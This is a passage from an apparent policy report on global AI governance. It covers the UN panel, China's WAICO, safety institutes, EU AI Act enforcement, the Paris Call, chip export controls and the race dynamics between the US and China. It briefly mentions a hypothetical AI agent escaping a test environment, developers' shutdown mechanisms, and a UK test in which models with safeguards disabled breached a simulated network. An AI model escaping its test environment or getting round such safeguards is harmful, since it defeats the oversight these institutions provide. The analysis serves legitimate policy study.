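Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that both assessments cover job losses, biological threats, personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. They saw this overlap as a sign of convergence. It is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be, because the assessments share a chair and much of the same literature. Institutions can also agree and be wrong, as those that monitored the euro area before 2010 were.

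A second assessment can correct the first one's mistakes of judgment, but it cannot make up for evidence that neither has. As a hypothetical example, suppose each assessment misses one important risk in five. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% of these risks. But suppose nobody has published any evidence on 10% of the risks, so both assessments are bound to miss them. If each still misses one in five overall, it misses a ninth of the remaining risks. Even if those remaining errors are independent, the share that both miss rises to about 11%.

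The missing evidence about AI is often inside companies. The Brookings participants complained that outsiders see little of how the leading developers manage risks, beyond what the companies choose to publish. A third review of the public literature would not fix that, because scientists would need access to models and internal records, and neither group has a right to it.

The UN panel extends the reach of scientific assessments more than it improves their accuracy. A government that had no part in the Bletchley process may find it harder to dismiss a body whose members it helped to appoint. But if the panel's assessment disagreed with the one from the Bletchley process, governments could engage in forum shopping by choosing whichever suits them. So far the two seem to agree closely enough to prevent this.

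### China's new organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. No Western country signed. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists Guterres among the guests.

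Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By early November the organization had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

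The agreement sets up a Council, which makes the decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the Council needs two-thirds of its members present and tries to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 signatories become members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those could outvote the other eight. Since no single state can block such a vote, the Council could avoid the kind of veto that left the WTO's Appellate Body without members. Magliveras warns that the high quorum may cause problems early on. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

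In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, written for Xinhua, 孙 and 周 (2026) describe three areas of work for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will train people and share technology with developing countries, match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and support the UN's role in AI governance. They add that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on any member's AI development. This promise is attractive to governments that fear falling behind, but it also means that WAICO was not built to restrain a race to develop AI.

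Technical standards are a partial exception. The RCC, an organization of communications authorities from former Soviet states, says WAICO's main functions include harmonizing standards and making systems work together. Common standards could eventually include safety rules, but they would probably first help members buy and run compatible products.

### How WAICO compares with other institutions

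A month before the signing, a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing tried to locate WAICO among existing institutions. Their draft study, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen international AI bodies and documents from public texts. The researchers recorded who may join and scored how broad the membership is, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. They gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, for a formalization score of up to five. To capture what each body cares about, they scored its emphasis on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculated:

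orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

These are some of the results:

| Institution or document | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | States in the region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
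| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | States in the region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The study concluded that no working multilateral body combined open membership, an agenda centered on development and no test of political values. None of the eight Western-led cases put a high emphasis on development, but six of the other seven did. WAICO would fill that gap, but in June it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose.

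The space is smaller than the study suggests. The formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that fully emphasized all five would score +1 rather than zero. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1.0, is open to every state and receives the highest rating for development. It differs from China's 2023 initiative by half a point, a gap one coder could easily add or remove. The researchers acknowledge that others might score individual cases differently and that they did not test whether independent coders would agree. They also compared WAICO's founding declaration with finished laws, and declarations tend to be broader. These problems may undermine the claim that WAICO's position is unique, though its contrast with the EU AI Act is large enough to hold despite them.

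WAICO's founding agreement has since given it a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and provision for a secretariat, which would raise its formalization score from one point to at least four, level with the Global Partnership on AI. But the scale measures what exists on paper, and in November Chinese officials were still working to get the organization running.

The researchers also made three predictions that can now be compared with the list of signatories. They expected members to be mostly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, which is largely what happened. They expected no political test for membership, and WAICO asks members only to accept general principles such as those of the UN Charter. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, which is correct, though Brazil and Serbia belong to both.

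### Rival pole or shelter for excluded states

Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call it "competitive regime creation" when dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one. These states could instead work for change from within, or take the issue to another existing body, as developing countries did with plant genes. Creating an institution takes more resources than either, but it lets the founders write the rules. Even the threat of leaving may win dissatisfied states concessions from the older institution.

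WAICO fits the description in some respects. China is outside the G7 and the OECD, and it has long wanted to write AI rules rather than accept other countries'. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that a Chinese institute sees AI governance as following two diverging paths, one based on WAICO, open-source models and development, and the other led by the United States and based on export controls. If WAICO's standards for AI agents diverged from American ones, companies would have to choose one or build for both.

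The other reading is that states join WAICO for what it offers them. The hundred or so states outside all the main AI initiatives would get a seat, a vote and perhaps some training and equipment, which would be reason to join even if China had no wish to challenge anyone. The Tsinghua-based researchers lean toward a version of this view, in which WAICO helps developing countries form a common position and take it to larger forums. WAICO's 38 signatories have about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, enough for a useful bloc but far from a majority.

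The signatories' behavior supports the second reading. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and mineral supply chains, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. A state that saw the two as hostile camps would be unlikely to do that. Xinhua also describes WAICO members as remaining free to cooperate with others. China may still want a rival bloc, but it will have to build one from states that prefer to deal with both sides.

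Some of the Brookings participants dismissed WAICO as mostly for show. They said it lacked clear commitments and that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This is a fair criticism of an organization with no track record. Their claim that WAICO included few African states is less convincing, since a third of the original signatories were African.

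### Which tasks these bodies perform

None of these bodies fully performs any of the tasks involved in restraining a race, responding to a crisis or overseeing developers. The table shows which task each comes closest to performing.

| Body | Closest task | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Detecting dangers | Yearly reports on published research, with no access to models |
| International AI Safety Report | Detecting dangers | No access to models, and no power to act on findings |
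| Global Dialogue | Agreeing on a limit | Military AI excluded, and results bind nobody |
| WAICO | Setting standards | The United States is not a member, and the agenda puts access first |

The UN bodies are charged with assessing and discussing AI, but they cannot compel the United States, China or their companies to do anything. WAICO includes China, one of the two leading AI powers, and could contribute to oversight if China let other members examine its developers. Such examinations are not among WAICO's stated functions, however, and China, as host, has promised members freedom from unnecessary constraints, so it is unlikely to be the first to accept them. For crisis response, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has suggested that the UN concentrate on detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, though no UN body currently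 has that duty.

The International AI Safety Report, which is not based on a treaty, is the clearest example of a scientific assessment influencing law. According to the Brookings participants, California drew on it for a law that requires developers to report incidents, and its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. A scientific assessment can therefore affect AI regulation in both the United States and China, provided that a legislature with authority over the companies decides to use it.

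## Safety institutes and EU law as joint oversight of AI developers

Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models directly, sometimes before release. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report lack this access. Most institutes cannot order a developer to do anything. The European Commission can, under the EU's AI Act, but it has much less experience of testing. Together, the institutes and the Commission could cover most of the oversight of developers, if developers give testers access to their models and the findings reach somebody who can act on them.

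### The network of institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. A year later, institutes and government offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States met with the European Commission in San Francisco to form a network. China was not a founding member. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The Commission is unusual among them because it also enforces a law.

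In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the loss of the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The new name matters less than it may seem to, because the network never had a regulatory role. Still, a group that defines itself by measurement is less likely to take on other work, such as warning governments about a dangerous model.

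The network's joint tests were mostly about testing methods. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. A larger group then tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the work of the AI systems that graded the answers. A third round, in 2025, covered AI agents. Members later met in Seoul and published a guide to good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

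Common testing methods help a regulator by making findings harder to dismiss. If two competent teams get different scores from the same model, a developer can easily dispute the worse one. But the exercises did not decide whether any model was safe enough to release. The first two also avoided the problem of access, because they used models whose weights anyone could download.

The institutes need the developer's consent to test the strongest closed models. The American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the British one also relies on voluntary cooperation. The developer can decide which version the testers see, for how long, and how much they learn about its training. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI law in *Guardrails for growth*. They include the lack of statutory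 powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, and a power to stop a dangerous system.

British ministers have sent mixed signals about closing these gaps. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the government proposed an addition to a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In early December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He feared that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if ministers want a power for exceptional cases rather than a general duty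 to test. Even so, developers have less reason to fear that power if they expect the government to worry about losing access to their technology.

### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission.

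These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take the following steps:

1. It can request documents and information from a provider.
2. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code.
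3. It can require the provider to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage becomes the higher limit once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation or for giving misleading information. This power is the main legal difference between the Commission and the institutes, since a developer that refuses access to the British institute breaks no law.

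The Commission's reach still has limits. A provider does not need a license before it launches a model, so the Commission will often examine models that people already use. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training or selling it outside the EU.

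The law is also largely untried. At the beginning of December 2026, the Commission had held its powers under the law for only four months, though it reportedly plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The disputed exemption for research

The Act leaves it unclear how far the Commission can look into a company before it releases a model. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that the law does not cover an accident during an internal test, however serious. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model gives this argument some support, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

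Under Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions," and an agent that escapes a test environment and enters another organization's computers is acting in the real world. The developer can answer that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not describe an escape.

The stronger reply is that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. Once a company has a covered model on the market, the Commission can also ask how the company manages that model's risks, including how it tested the model. The hardest case is an unreleased model that a company uses only for its own research. The company can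 contest the Commission's authority over such a model unless the courts or the EU's legislators clarify the exemption.

Oversight of AI developers that begins when a model goes on sale could miss much of the risk, because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a voluntary promise by governments and companies, covers some of this disputed ground. It came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted, partly by video, on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed six governments and ten companies, and left the text open to others. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, listed nine governments (Bahrain, Britain,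 Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the first list, was missing from the second.

The developers promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use." This is the most valuable part of the Call because it covers the stages where it is unclear how far EU law applies. The signers did not set a deadline for building the mechanisms or appoint anyone to check that they work.

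The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." A company that already allows some testing could reasonably conclude that it doesn't need to change anything. The signers of the declaration also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but this means little in countries without such standards.

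The participants also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They recognized a role for the safety institutes' network in making results comparable. On warnings, they recognized the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help." They have not yet created such a mechanism or agreed that they need one.

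The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. However, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The EU is not on the Dutch list either, although three of its member states are. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacked means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, but OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that most need oversight, and their public promises give governments and journalists something specific to ask about.

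Britain may be able to raise the subject with the absent governments when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027, since both the United States and China are members. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) recorded plans to put AI at the top of the agenda and advance work on international standards.

### A test result from London

One finding, published on 1 December 2026, can be followed through these institutions. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run, and described this as a rapid advance since April. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models are capable of rather than what an ordinary customer can make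 them do.

The handoffs inside Britain worked well. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency, had reviewed the design of the simulated network. Its response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warned that AI's progress had changed the risks for all organizations and told them to reassess their defenses immediately. Because both bodies published their findings, defenders in other countries could use the warning too.

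The finding had much less effect on the developer. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model a few days later, about two weeks before the institute published the result. At launch, OpenAI had itself already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute said its results supported that rating. Nobody in the British government had a statutory power to delay the launch while officials considered the test.

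| Body | Connection to the finding | Power over the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supplied the model and had rated it "Critical" | Can change, restrict or withdraw it |
| AI Security Institute | Ran the test | None |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Reviewed the network's design | Can warn and advise possible victims |
| European Commission | Could read the public report, and belongs to the institutes' network | Can investigate, restrict EU sales and fine |
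| American safety institute | Could read the public report, and belongs to the institutes' network | None |

The Commission is the only public body in the table with direct legal power over the model, but no rule requires Britain to send it the result. Britain left the EU before the AI Act existed, so the Act places no reporting duty on the British government. The network's mission statement expresses only intent, and the Paris Call includes a promise to publish but no timetable.

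The British report could reach the Commission indirectly in two ways. The first is through the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed. Signatories promise to give the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk, including available reports from certain independent evaluators. If the British test counts as one of those evaluations, the company that the institute tested would pass the report to the Commission. The second is through an alert from the scientific panel that advises the Commission under the AI Act. The panel can send a formal warning when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU, and it could base that warning on the British report. It does not have to issue an alert, and if it does, the Commission decides what to do.

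The British result would be a good reason for the Commission to start an investigation, but the Commission would need more evidence before it could restrict the model. OpenAI could object that the test reveals little about the product on sale, which has its safeguards on. The Commission might reply that somebody could bypass the safeguards or steal the model, but it would probably need its own evaluation with the safeguards on, including evidence of how easily they fail.

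The link with the United States is no firmer. Britain and the United States made a voluntary agreement in 2024 for their institutes to share information and work on joint tests. The American institute cannot stop a model's release, and Congress is still debating whether any federal agency should have that power. Britain made a similar arrangement with Canada in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced closer sharing of information on the capabilities and risks of advanced models, and work toward coordinated evaluations. This is a reasonable way to spread knowledge among testers, but Canada's institute also has no power to restrain OpenAI.

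The rule that most directly attached consequences to the finding was OpenAI's own. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level and had therefore expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls. This may well have been a serious response, but the company wrote the threshold, decided when a model had reached it, and can revise it.

### Whether more testers make oversight more reliable

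Several independent testers should be harder to mislead or capture than one. An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill may soften its findings or avoid asking for access the developer would refuse. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as following a delicate path while calls for regulation grow. A second tester in another country, with a different budget and answering to a different government, can expose a lenient result. Private testers add to the variety. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, found a sharp increase in the model's cyber capability before the British institute published its results.

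The December report is only weak evidence that the British institute is independent. The institute published an alarming result about OpenAI, which it relies on for access, but OpenAI had already disclosed much the same thing. A result that contradicted OpenAI's own rating would have been stronger evidence.

Research on pollution auditors suggests that capture is a real danger and that the terms of employment matter. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues found that auditors whom factories chose and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, even when actual emissions were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. Government AI testers do not depend on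 fees from developers, which helps, but a developer can still choose which testers to admit.

Whether extra testers help depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. Suppose each of three testers independently has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If a failed test by any one of them blocks a release, the model gets through only if all three miss the flaw, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the developer can forum-shop, releasing the model as soon as any one tester passes it, the probability is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. That is more than twice the risk with a single tester, and each additional tester would raise it further.

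Neither rule applies now, because no institute's verdict can block a release. Like the two scientific assessments, the testers may all miss the same things if they depend on the same incomplete information.

The opposing view is that each body gives the others an excuse to do less. A company can tell the Commission that the British have tested its model and tell the British that it complies with European law. A minister can leave oversight to the countries where the developers are based. Reynolds came close to doing so when he argued that the concentration of advanced AI in the United States and China limited what British law could achieve. He may be right about Britain acting alone, but if every smaller country reasons the same way, oversight depends on the United States and China, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

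On balance, the case for several testers is stronger, because the British institute has produced evidence that the Commission might have taken much longer to obtain. The institute would contribute more to oversight if a regulator had to respond to its serious findings, even if only by publishing a reason for doing nothing. However, developers may admit testers partly because the testers are not regulators, and could become less willing if every result went straight to a body that can fine them. Limiting this requirement to the most serious findings would reduce the problem but not remove it.

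### Developers that decline testing

The consequences of refusing a test, for a developer outside the EU, depend on who asks and where the developer sells its models. Refusing the British institute carries no penalty under current law. The institute can still buy access to the public version after release, but it will normally have to test the model with its safeguards on and without the company's internal records.

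A company that sells its model in the EU and refuses a Commission evaluation risks a fine and eventually the loss of that market. This is a serious threat to a company with many European customers but less so to one with few, and a developer may prefer to stay out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from European users, citing uncertainty about regulation there, so Reynolds's fear of losing access has some basis. A threat to withdraw would be less credible if the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan all required testing, because the company would have to give up all four markets.

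The Commission would also have to consider the reaction in Washington. The EU has backed down before on rules for foreign companies, as it did over airline emissions.

A developer that stays out of the EU generally has no duty to submit to an evaluation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company takes on the provider's legal duties, though it may know very little about how the developer trained the model. People outside Europe could still use the original model to attack European computers.

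Developers that publish their models' weights cannot prevent outside testing. The American institute evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025 without needing its permission. But although the Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model from the European market, it has no practical way to recover copies of the weights that others have already made.

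## Chip export controls, US–China talks and the race to build stronger AI

Governments cannot recall a published model, but they can restrict the chips that developers need to train and run the next one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, with help from the Netherlands and Japan. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Both measures affect the governments whose consent matters most in an AI race.

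### What the coalition controls

American officials judge a chip mainly by its total processing performance. This score is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Since 2023 a chip that scores 4,800 or more has needed a license for sale to China. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for Chinese buyers, scores about 2,400. A second test, which divides the score by the chip's area, makes it harder to get around the limit by linking many smaller chips. The controls also cover the fast memory that AI chips need.

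The American government has changed its policy several times. In April 2025 it began to require licenses for the H20 too. It then allowed sales in return for a share of the revenue, and in January 2026 it agreed to consider the much stronger H200 case by case. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported in September that the chips licensed for China were still not reaching buyers.

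Controls on chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equally good ones, so the coalition also restricts chipmaking machines. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has not let it deliver one to China. Chipmakers can buy slightly older printing machines from either ASML or Japan's Nikon. Other Japanese companies are strong in equipment for coating and cleaning wafers, and American companies in equipment for etching and inspection.

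A government can block sales of a chipmaking machine on its own if the only company that makes it is based there. Otherwise, a ban by one country mostly moves sales to competitors elsewhere, so how well the controls work depends on the laxest supplier country. The United States restricted its own equipment in October 2022, but Japan's controls began only in July 2023 and the Netherlands' that September. Chinese chip factories stocked up in the meantime. China's share of machine sales at the Dutch company ASML rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third.

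The United States can pressure its partners because it claims legal authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. In December 2024 it exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment from a broad new rule based on that authority, since both countries had their own controls. But the three governments never published the understanding they reached in January 2023, and each still makes its own licensing decisions. No common body is responsible for keeping their controls aligned.

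The Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members coordinate their exports of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, may be poorly suited to coordinating chip export controls. Members agree on common lists by consensus, and each applies them through its own law. They cannot veto each other's exports, although members of the arrangement's Cold War predecessor could. Its members include Russia but not China, and its founding text prohibits directing it against any state or group of states.

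Controls aimed at China therefore fit poorly in the arrangement, even if Russia could be persuaded to accept the technical lists. The United States and its partners still use those lists as a base, but they have adopted their newest chip controls outside the arrangement. States moved the neglected task of dealing with HFCs to a nearly universal treaty, whereas a few suppliers took chip controls out of a broad institution because they could act faster without it. The drawback is that China has not accepted the limits and has strong reasons to work around them.

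### The November 2026 rule on remote use

The original controls applied to chips that crossed borders, which left a large gap. A Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in a data center abroad and train a model there. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

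This makes the countries that host the data centers more important to the controls. An operator has to know who its customers are, but a Chinese developer might rent through a subsidiary or a reseller. American officials can trace a shipment of chips more easily than they can find out who is using those chips a year later.

The rule may not be the last. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defense bill.

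### How much the controls have slowed China

The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimated that the Chinese site had about 7% of the American site's computing capacity, a roughly fourteenfold gap. The UN panel's figures for the 500 largest AI supercomputers imply a smaller gap between the two countries, of about fivefold. The panel's figures are the better guide to the national gap because they cover many sites. But both estimates count computers by location, so they leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

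Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips rather than electricity, which China has in abundance. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. One would expect this if the controls on chipmaking machines were effective, but Huawei might have trailed Nvidia even without them.

More direct evidence comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of access, and people close to the company may have reasons to exaggerate. Still, it connects one developer's schedule to the chips that the new rule covers.

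Chinese developers are also finding substitutes. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese company, said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' requests is generally easier to move to a new chip than training, which needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks. So the controls may keep holding back training for some time after Chinese companies can serve customers with domestic chips.

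China's best open models are only some months behind the strongest public American ones, despite the difference in computing power. Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nowhere near enough to stop them from competing.

### China's counter-controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, and open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register the listed technologies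 in advance.

The United States wants to stop Chinese developers from using its chips remotely, whereas China wants its companies to use remote access to keep foreign customers without handing over the underlying technology. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. That aim is plausible for dangerous models, but the draft would not limit what Chinese companies may build at home. It would also give officials in Beijing some control over which countries receive the technology that WAICO has promised to share.

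China can retaliate more strongly with minerals, because it dominates the supply of several that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the latest American chip rule.

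### Why slowing a rival is not mutual restraint

Each government can use export controls to hold the other back without accepting any limit itself. A simple game shows the difference. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to the United States, then to China. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | China holds back | China races |
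|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 3 by racing and 1 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 3 even though each would get 6 if both held back.

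Now suppose that export controls make racing less productive for China. Whenever China races, it loses one point and the United States gains one.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| United States races | 8, 1 | 4, 2 |

Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, racing gives China 7 points instead of 6 and the United States 8 instead of 6. If the other side races, racing gives China 2 instead of 1 and the United States 4 instead of 2. Before the controls, moving from a race to mutual restraint gained each side three points. It now gains China four and the United States two, so controls can give China more reason to want a deal and the United States less reason to offer one.

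Much stronger controls would not solve this. If they shifted three points instead of one, China would do better to hold back regardless of what the United States did. But the United States would still get 8 points by racing and only 6 by holding back, so it would race alone. That might satisfy someone who mainly fears a Chinese lead, but not someone who fears that any developer moving too fast could lose control of its systems.

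An agreement needs a penalty that applies to both sides. In the first table, a state that breaks a deal while the other keeps it gains two points. If the penalty for being caught is four points, the deal holds only if both sides expect cheating to be caught more than half the time. The United States could penalize China by withholding chips, and China could penalize the United States by withholding minerals. Each government now uses these measures for its own purposes, and the two have not agreed on a limit on AI development that either could be punished for breaking.

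The prisoner's dilemma may be too pessimistic. A government that believed it might lose control of its own AI systems could value winning the race at only 5, less than mutual restraint. With the other values from the first table, it would then want to hold back if it were more than two-thirds confident that the other side would too.

A government needs much more confidence that its rival will hold back if losing the race looks catastrophic. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. If a government values being left behind at −16 instead of 1, it should hold back only if it is more than 95% confident that its rival will too. So even a government that takes the dangers of AI seriously could rationally race if it distrusts its rival enough.

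The British think tank Chatham House thinks that neither power can accept enforceable limits at present. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and that China cannot let outsiders inspect confidential model weights and training processes. The first argument is the weaker one, because a government worried about a race would want a treaty to slow China, which domestic regulation does not do. The second is a serious obstacle, though some limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs, might be checked through chips and electricity use rather than weights.

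### The developers' calls to slow down

In 2026 many people inside AI companies asked for limits on the race, which suggests that the companies were not content with it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with the support of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk.

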